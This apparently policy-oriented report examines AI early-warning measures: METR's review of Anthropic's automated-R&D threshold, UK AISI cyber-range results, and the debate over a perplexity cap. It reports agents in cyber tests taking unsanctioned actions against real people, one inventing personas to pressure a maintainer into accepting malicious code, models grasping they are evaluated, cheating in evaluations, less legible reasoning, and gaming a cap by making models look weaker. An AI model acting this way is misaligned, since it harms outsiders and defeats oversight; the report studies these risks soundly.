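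METR assessed the August report in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

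Cotra takes the firmer view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She took no part in the assessment and bases her view on its public version. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The wording of the threshold favours Cotra because it doesn't require proof. Anthropic needs only to "expect" a doubling, and AI needs only to be a plausible cause. But METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall progress. Whether the threshold is met also depends on which earlier period is used for the fastest sustained rate. It would not be met with the estimate of 1.4 for all developers.

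This warning came late. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the public learned of the possibility about 16 weeks afterwards. At twice the old speed, 16 weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. METR could hardly have published much sooner, since its investigation took eleven weeks and it published one week after finishing.

It is also hard to find a decision that resulted from the assessment. On September 12, almost seven weeks before METR finished its work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. On November 5, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

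### What the redactions cost

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and explain which findings depended on the removed material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He added that Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons.

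METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. It wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" for questions this important. Trusting METR's honesty doesn't solve the problem, because readers can't examine the hidden evidence themselves and much of it has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it.

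McCandlish's argument is strong for the details of training methods, because a rival who learned which change had doubled Anthropic's efficiency could copy it. It is weaker for figures that show only the size of an effect, though even those could encourage rivals to hurry. His two reasons also don't always apply to the same facts. A company has a commercial motive to hide many facts that would be harmless to publish, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular cut.

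The timing adds to the difficulty because Anthropic was preparing what Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes as possibly the largest initial public offering ever. News of faster progress might please investors but alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious whether the company would want the evidence to show it. METR, which is funded by donations, at least had no direct financial stake in the answer.

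One remedy would be to let more people see the full report without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi supports the idea. A second evaluator with the same access could also test whether METR's 80% is a reasonable reading of the evidence and whether other readings are reasonable too.

### Publishing indicators instead

METR's investigation took eleven weeks and covered one company. A company could instead regularly publish a few internal figures, so that outsiders can follow the trend without seeing the methods behind it.

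Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of code contributed per employee, which shows that engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The figure is easy to collect, but an AI that writes long-winded programs would also raise it.

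In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its products. This kind of figure saturates as a benchmark does. Once AI writes 90% of the code, the share can grow by only 10 percentage points, however much more capable the models become.

OpenAI has released figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks. These come closer to what outsiders want to know, although OpenAI grades the results itself. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data of comparable detail and quality.

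The records METR examined suggest other possible measures of progress. The ratio of spending on AI agents to spending on staff would show how far a company is shifting work from people to machines, but it doesn't measure how useful the agents are, and it would fall if the models became cheaper. The computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability would be a more direct measure of research progress, since better methods lower it. Companies would be most reluctant to publish this figure, because competitors could learn from it how much room for improvement remains.

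Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write, which is one reason its figure is still informative. If regulators or investors began to judge the company by that number, Anthropic could easily raise or lower it. Regular publication would therefore work best if an evaluator such as METR occasionally checked a few published figures against the company's records. These checks would require much less access than explaining what caused the acceleration, and Anthropic would have far less to redact.

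## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: warning of a dangerous ability

Anthropic did most of the measuring for its own research threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models since 2023 for a different danger, the ability to break into computer networks. It has published enough dated results to check whether they gave anyone time to prepare.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

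AISI began by questioning chatbots about hacking. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 95 of these challenges, at four levels of difficulty. They are easy to score, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they are much simpler than real attacks and mostly leave out the monitoring that an attacker would have to avoid.

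A real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether AI models can carry out such attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a small corporate network with a 32-step attack that runs from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

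The model gets a goal and access to the network, then works alone until it succeeds or uses up its computing budget. For The Last Ones, the budget is 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). AISI usually repeats the test ten times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next try, and records how many steps each run completed. The step count is useful for early warning because, even if one model gets only halfway along the chain and takes over nothing, a later one might succeed.

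AISI runs these tests with the developers' misuse filters off, to find out what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. That suits a warning system, because filters can fail. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the government department that runs AISI, reports that every system AISI had tested by December 2025 had safeguards that could be bypassed in some way. AISI owns the ranges and publishes the results, but it depends on companies to provide access to their models voluntarily.

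To track progress over a longer period, AISI uses shorter tasks and calculates a time horizon, much as METR does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success threshold and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Experts have timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on estimates for the rest.

### The results in order

| Made public | Model | Test | Result |
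|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Models of 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | about 50% solved, up from under 9% in 2023 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | finished 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | finished 6 of 10 runs |
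| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | finished 3 of 10 runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | failed every run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | finished 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | finished 12 of 12 runs |

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole of The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 was the second, a few weeks later. According to The Decoder, AISI took this to mean that the ability came from general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, not from anything specific to one model. A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same product name, then succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never done.

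The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It built harder ranges to find out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the hardest of them, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design. AISI deliberately built in no route to the goal, so a model could succeed only by finding one the designers had not prepared.

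On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a reliable ability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only 5% of the time.

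Both Astra models got perfect scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Two features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching it or responding to incidents. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore much better evidence of what these models can do once they are partway into a network than of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

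The lack of defenders may matter more than the setup error. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at discovering and exploiting weaknesses, scoring 100% rather than 85% on one set of challenges. On evasion, the two models' scores were 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so it did not test an ability in which Astra had hardly improved. Irregular also concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's result unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened" or the setup error made a large difference.

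### How many months of warning?

How much warning the tests gave depends on which ability counts as dangerous. If it is taking over a small, weakly defended network, the first clear sign came in April 2025, when a model first completed one of AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones a year later. But AISI presented the April milestone to the public in its first trends report, in December 2025, less than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

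If the dangerous ability is taking over a hardened network, Mythos Preview's success in April was the warning sign. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five months later, and the public learned three months after that release that Astra could beat Zero Energy.

In February 2026, AISI also calculated internally that the cyber time horizon of AI models was doubling every 4.7 months, rather than the eight months it had estimated in November. It did not share this result at once. A minister's letter gave a rounded figure of four months on April 15, after Mythos Preview was announced, and AISI explained the calculation in May.

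Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. If AISI started after the April result, the test was ready at about the same time as the first model that could beat it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year and that progress still exceeded them.

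The final improvement was abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in use by July, failed every run, while the model OpenAI released in September succeeded in every completed run. The Last Ones has a chain of steps to count, so its score reflects partial success. A network without a planned route has no set list of steps to count. AISI made the test more realistic, but this probably made it worse at showing that a model was getting close to success.

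### What people did about it

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave software makers access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own products, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes. AISI's results supported that decision but can't have caused it, because Anthropic acted before AISI had published anything.

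OpenAI's written rule for this ability is to rate a model "Critical" if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, "High". Before releasing Astra with stronger safeguards, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for the new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught the requests it did not refuse. OpenAI also monitors everything Astra does, including its reasoning, and introduced an alignment check that can block a model before staff use it. The Zero Energy result came three months after these steps and supported the Critical rating.

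The British government responded within days, mostly with advice. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that in a letter of April 15, the minister Liz Kendall cited AISI's findings and urged company boards to discuss cyber risks regularly. Richard Horne, the head of NCSC, called models like Mythos "warning shots". But Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that he did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the models were "not finding new attacks". By December, AISI was describing new techniques that the Astra models had devised during its tests.

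The US administration announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14. It uses models such as Mythos to tell defenders which weaknesses to fix first, according to S&P Global.

Binding rules have been slower to arrive. In October British ministers promised stronger protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. After the December result, NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity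 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### How low the alarm must sit

An early-warning threshold has to be further below the dangerous level if the ability grows quickly or people take a long time to react.

Suppose evaluators test the best models every three months, and companies and governments need another three months to respond. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices for three months, and the response takes effect three months after that, so the ability has six months to grow.

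If ability doubles every d months, then over T months:

growth = 2^(T ÷ d)

highest safe alarm level = dangerous level ÷ growth

METR's November figure for the doubling time on its own tasks was 3.6 months. At that rate, growth over six months is 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2-fold, so the alarm must be set below a third of the dangerous level. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, growth is 1.8-fold, and the alarm can be set just above half the dangerous level.

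| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Alarm level (share of dangerous level) | Growth in 12 months | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 31% | 10.1-fold | 10% |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4-fold | 41% | 5.9-fold | 17% |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 55% | 3.3-fold | 30% |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7-fold | 59% | 2.8-fold | 35% |

For example, if the dangerous level were a 20-hour time horizon, the warning would have to come at 6.3 hours with the fastest growth in the table, or at 11 hours if the time horizon doubled every seven months.

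The 12-month columns are more realistic for anything that needs a law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Kendall mentioned in her April letter, was still in the House of Lords in October. But models that are far from dangerous will set off an alarm placed at a tenth of the dangerous level, and people may start to ignore it.

Defenders may get some extra time because most attackers can't use a leading company's model with its filters off. They have to wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July AISI found that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI warned, however, that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open models would match the latest jumps as quickly.

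Those jumps are also a problem for the formula, which assumes that ability grows smoothly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both of AISI's trend lines, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview was about 3.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Both figures are uncertain, but if they are accurate, a rise that large would be enough for one new model to use up the whole six-month margin. To allow for another jump of that size on top of six months' growth, the alarm would have to be set at about 9% of the dangerous level.

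The calculation also needs a scale that can be divided, so that half or a third of the dangerous level is meaningful. Hours of human work can be divided this way, but OpenAI's "Critical" level can't, because the company defines it in words. AISI does measure its tasks in hours, but it has almost no tasks hard enough to measure further progress. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

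### When a result is too low

A test can also fail to warn of a dangerous ability because it understates what the model can do, and a low token limit alone can cause this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. If AISI had allowed only the 2.5 million it gives models in its time-horizon tasks, the model would have stopped after about 3% of that and almost certainly failed. AISI knows that the low limit understates ability, but keeps it so that old and new models can be compared, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

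These are two different purposes, and a safety threshold needs the higher figure. If weak elicitation halves a model's measured horizon, an alarm that should be set at 31% of the dangerous level has to drop to about 16%. The correction will also vary between models, because newer models gain more from a large budget. AISI's blog post on test-time computing found that raising the budget changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

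AISI also regards the Zero Energy scores as a minimum. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human partner could each raise them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, and models can learn a lot about where they are. In April, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

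OffSeq's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find zero days*, a secondhand summary, reports that GPT-6 Astra is more aware of being evaluated than earlier models. It doesn't show whether this awareness affected any score. AISI has not reported that a model failed one of its ranges on purpose, and the simplest explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's failures is that Zero Energy was too hard for it.

Undetected cheating pushes scores the other way, and in July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

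### Tests that reached real people

In a cyber test, evaluators have a capable agent attack a target, and on several occasions in 2026 agents attacked real targets outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test in late July. AISI ran a challenge 122 times using seven models, with misuse filters turned off and internet access turned on. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

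Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so these counts may overstate the difference between the models. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, in which later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left for them.

AISI partly blamed its own set-up. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring picked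 up unusual traffic. AISI then shut the tests down within an hour. NCSC later warned that detecting such incidents afterwards isn't enough.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

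In these incidents, the models had reason to think they were being tested, and that belief may have made them more dangerous. This complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that a model will behave better when it knows it is in a test. The evidence in AISI's case is mixed, and the institute can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. It also based a new evaluation on the episode. In simulations published on September 28, GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

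AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This protected outsiders but also removed resources a real attacker would have, which may have lowered the score.

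## OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply: a shared number for setting limits

AISI's cyber ranges track one dangerous ability. By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies also wanted a measure of general ability, because they had begun to discuss slowing down together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies in September to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and agents in an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Amodei wants each company to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on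 the rate of progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needs to pace itself.

Limiting progress requires a way to measure it, but in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Anthropic's first steps are also hard to check. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training starts.

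Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by log-perplexity and use it to set shared limits.

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Later stages, mostly reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, describes the model after the first stage only. It is the model's average error on text it hasn't seen:

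log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for this measure.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.32, so the log-perplexity, which is the negative of their average, is 0.83. Raising e to the power −0.83 gives 0.44, the geometric mean of the four probabilities. This is lower than their ordinary average of 0.5 because low values affect a geometric mean more. If the model had made a confident mistake on the third token, giving it a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the log-perplexity would nearly double, to 1.58.

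OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model. The geometric mean probability of the right token therefore rose from 40% to 47% over more than three years. This small gain per token compounds over a passage. For 100 tokens, the newer model gives the correct text a probability e¹⁵ times as high, or more than three million times.

### Pachocki's argument

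Pachocki thinks of a pretrained model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. In his view, prompting and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created, so the quality of the predictions is what people should watch. He links these abilities to OpenAI's scores:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
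|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but he expects something |

He also argues that perplexity remains useful as models improve. GPT-4 largely saturated the exams of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, and most of today's tests would make little sense for those early models. OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout, although it has changed the text it tests on.

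Pachocki uses mathematics as an example of how suddenly an ability can arrive. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, solutions to questions that some of its staff had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Yet going from 0.80 to 0.76 raises the typical probability by only two percentage points. People watching the curve could know that something might be about to change, but Pachocki admits that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would come at which score.

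Some earlier research supports the idea of thresholds. Du (2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed similarly on a range of tasks, whatever their size, and that on some tasks they did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level. But those models shared their training text, tokenizer and architecture, and models from rival companies seldom share all three.

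Pachocki expects the next sudden change to come in pretraining research. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of basic advances there as soon as 2027, and that alignment work probably wouldn't keep pace. He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

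He doesn't say where the limit should be, and there may be little time to decide. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model that OpenAI had in November. Another drop of that size would take OpenAI to 0.70.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the plan in a statement from OpenAI. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They complained that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions, such as its pause in September, without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". But an IQ score compares a person with other people, and OpenAI has given no human score on its test, so nobody can tell from a score of 0.70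 how far a model exceeds human ability.

### Four admitted weaknesses

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with the proposal. Companies use different test text and training data, which makes their results hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. And nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because even a perfect predictor couldn't foresee everything in real text.

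The unknown floor makes it hard to say how far apart two limits are. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.68 would remove half of the rest. If the floor were 0.30, the same two falls would remove only 25% and 17%. Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, which would mean that evenly spaced limits allow larger and larger leaps.

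### Which model would a cap stop?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it would make a poor basis for a limit.

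His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how Kaplan set their losses beside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The last column shows what a rule against any loss below 0.88 would have done:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Under a cap at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
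| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The cap stops GPT-4.5 but lets through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the cap doesn't help, because any level that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 scores of 142.7 and 147.1 on the public version of the index, so the gains don't come from a quirk of Anthropic's version. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

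Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect a strong model, but a model with a high loss may still be strong.

Pachocki could argue that a cap on loss should restrain what a model could become. OpenAI got from GPT-4o's score of 127 to o3's 149 with hardly any change in loss. If similar reinforcement learning had added the same 22 points to GPT-4.5, it would have scored 159. That figure is a guess, but it shows why someone might want to stop GPT-4.5 first. This defence doesn't cover o3, which was the strongest of the four models as they existed.

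The longer record also favours Kaplan, because a regulator who watched only loss would have missed the faster progress in 2024 and perhaps overreacted in 2026. Zvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models arrived and public capability scores began to rise faster during that period. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the ECI.

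But Pachocki never proposed a limit on perplexity alone. A rule that stops a model if its loss is below 0.88 *or* its AECI is above 140 would stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 and allow GPT-4o. Kaplan's example is a strong argument against clearing a model based on its loss alone, but loss could still be one of several triggers for stopping a model.

### What Anthropic's curve adds

Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic has not released. 机器之心 gives these figures for 2026:

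| Claude model | Month | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In the table, a model's loss predicts its AECI only slightly better than its age does, so the support for Pachocki is weaker than it first appears. The seven models make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher AECI. Of the 18 pairs from different months, the newer model has the higher AECI in 17. Zvi raises the same doubt about OpenAI's mathematics results, where lower loss came with better mathematics. He argues that everything about AI models keeps improving, so one needn't have caused the other.

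Dates can't separate the models in the three pairs from the same month, but the model with the lower loss won each time. That is mildly encouraging, though coin tosses would also pick all three winners one time in eight.

The table also shows how loss could give early warning. The model Anthropic had internally in August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which customers got in November. If Anthropic had published the August figure immediately, outsiders would have known roughly how good a base the public model would have three months later.

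Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, had suspected that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures, and argued that OpenAI's disclosure showed they couldn't be very commercially sensitive. Zvi thought securities law might keep Anthropic quiet until December 14, but Anthropic published on December 4.

### When a company wants to look weak

Goodhart's law usually describes people who push a score up, but under a limit, a developer gains by making its model look worse. Kaplan argues that doing this with loss would have almost no downside. In his examples, listed by 机器之心, a company could change how it reduces the size of the model's updates near the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or switch to text diffusion, which doesn't aim to predict one token after another. It could even leave the test text in a format that the model isn't used to. Any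 of these could worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished product.

None of this requires bad faith, since engineers under a cap would stop caring about steps that only lower the loss. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, but a company that wants a lower ECI score must sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan makes the index sound safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because its memory settings differed, though both scores were valid. A company near an ECI limit could use the weaker set-up for the official test and sell the stronger one. An auditor could at least compare the official score with the performance of the product customers get. Loss can't be checked against a product in this way, unless the auditor can run the base model.

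A company close to the limit wants its perplexity to look high, but a company that is raising money will want it to look low if investors come to read perplexity as "model IQ".

### More reinforcement learning, or less?

Kaplan's third objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining will probably take smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. They might also move next-token prediction into this later stage, where the cap doesn't apply. He thinks the result could be less safe.

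Kaplan's evidence comes from automated audits of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. From the smallest base model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan's explanation is that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. Reinforcement learning carries a different risk. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model to optimise for its score.

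This is weak evidence for a policy claim. It covers only four models, and the total improvement is 16%. Fable 5.2 also had the highest evaluation awareness, as Kaplan points out, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being audited. The audits also didn't compare the two options a cap would create, a weaker base model with heavy reinforcement learning and a stronger base model with less.

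Pachocki has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads its chain of thought can't see it. Kaplan concedes much of this. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan answers that companies can make their monitoring models stronger too. Stronger monitors may be enough to catch an agent that tampers with a test, but his answer is less convincing for a plan that never appears in the text.

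Pachocki's milestone would address this risk directly by requiring companies to first find a way of monitoring that doesn't depend on legible reasoning. Kaplan would use several measures instead of a single number. He would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Companies would also wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research, a version of Amodei's 14-day rule.

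Kaplan thinks total training compute, which regulators already use, is a much worse guide to ability than loss. He confirmed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Better methods lower the loss, but a count of operations doesn't reflect them.

### Different tokens, different text

Anthropic's losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225, and OpenAI's fall from 0.99 to 0.732. Each company uses its own text and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and the lower figures don't mean that Anthropic is three times better at predicting text. A cap of 0.70 applied to Anthropic's figures would have banned Claude 1 in March 2023.

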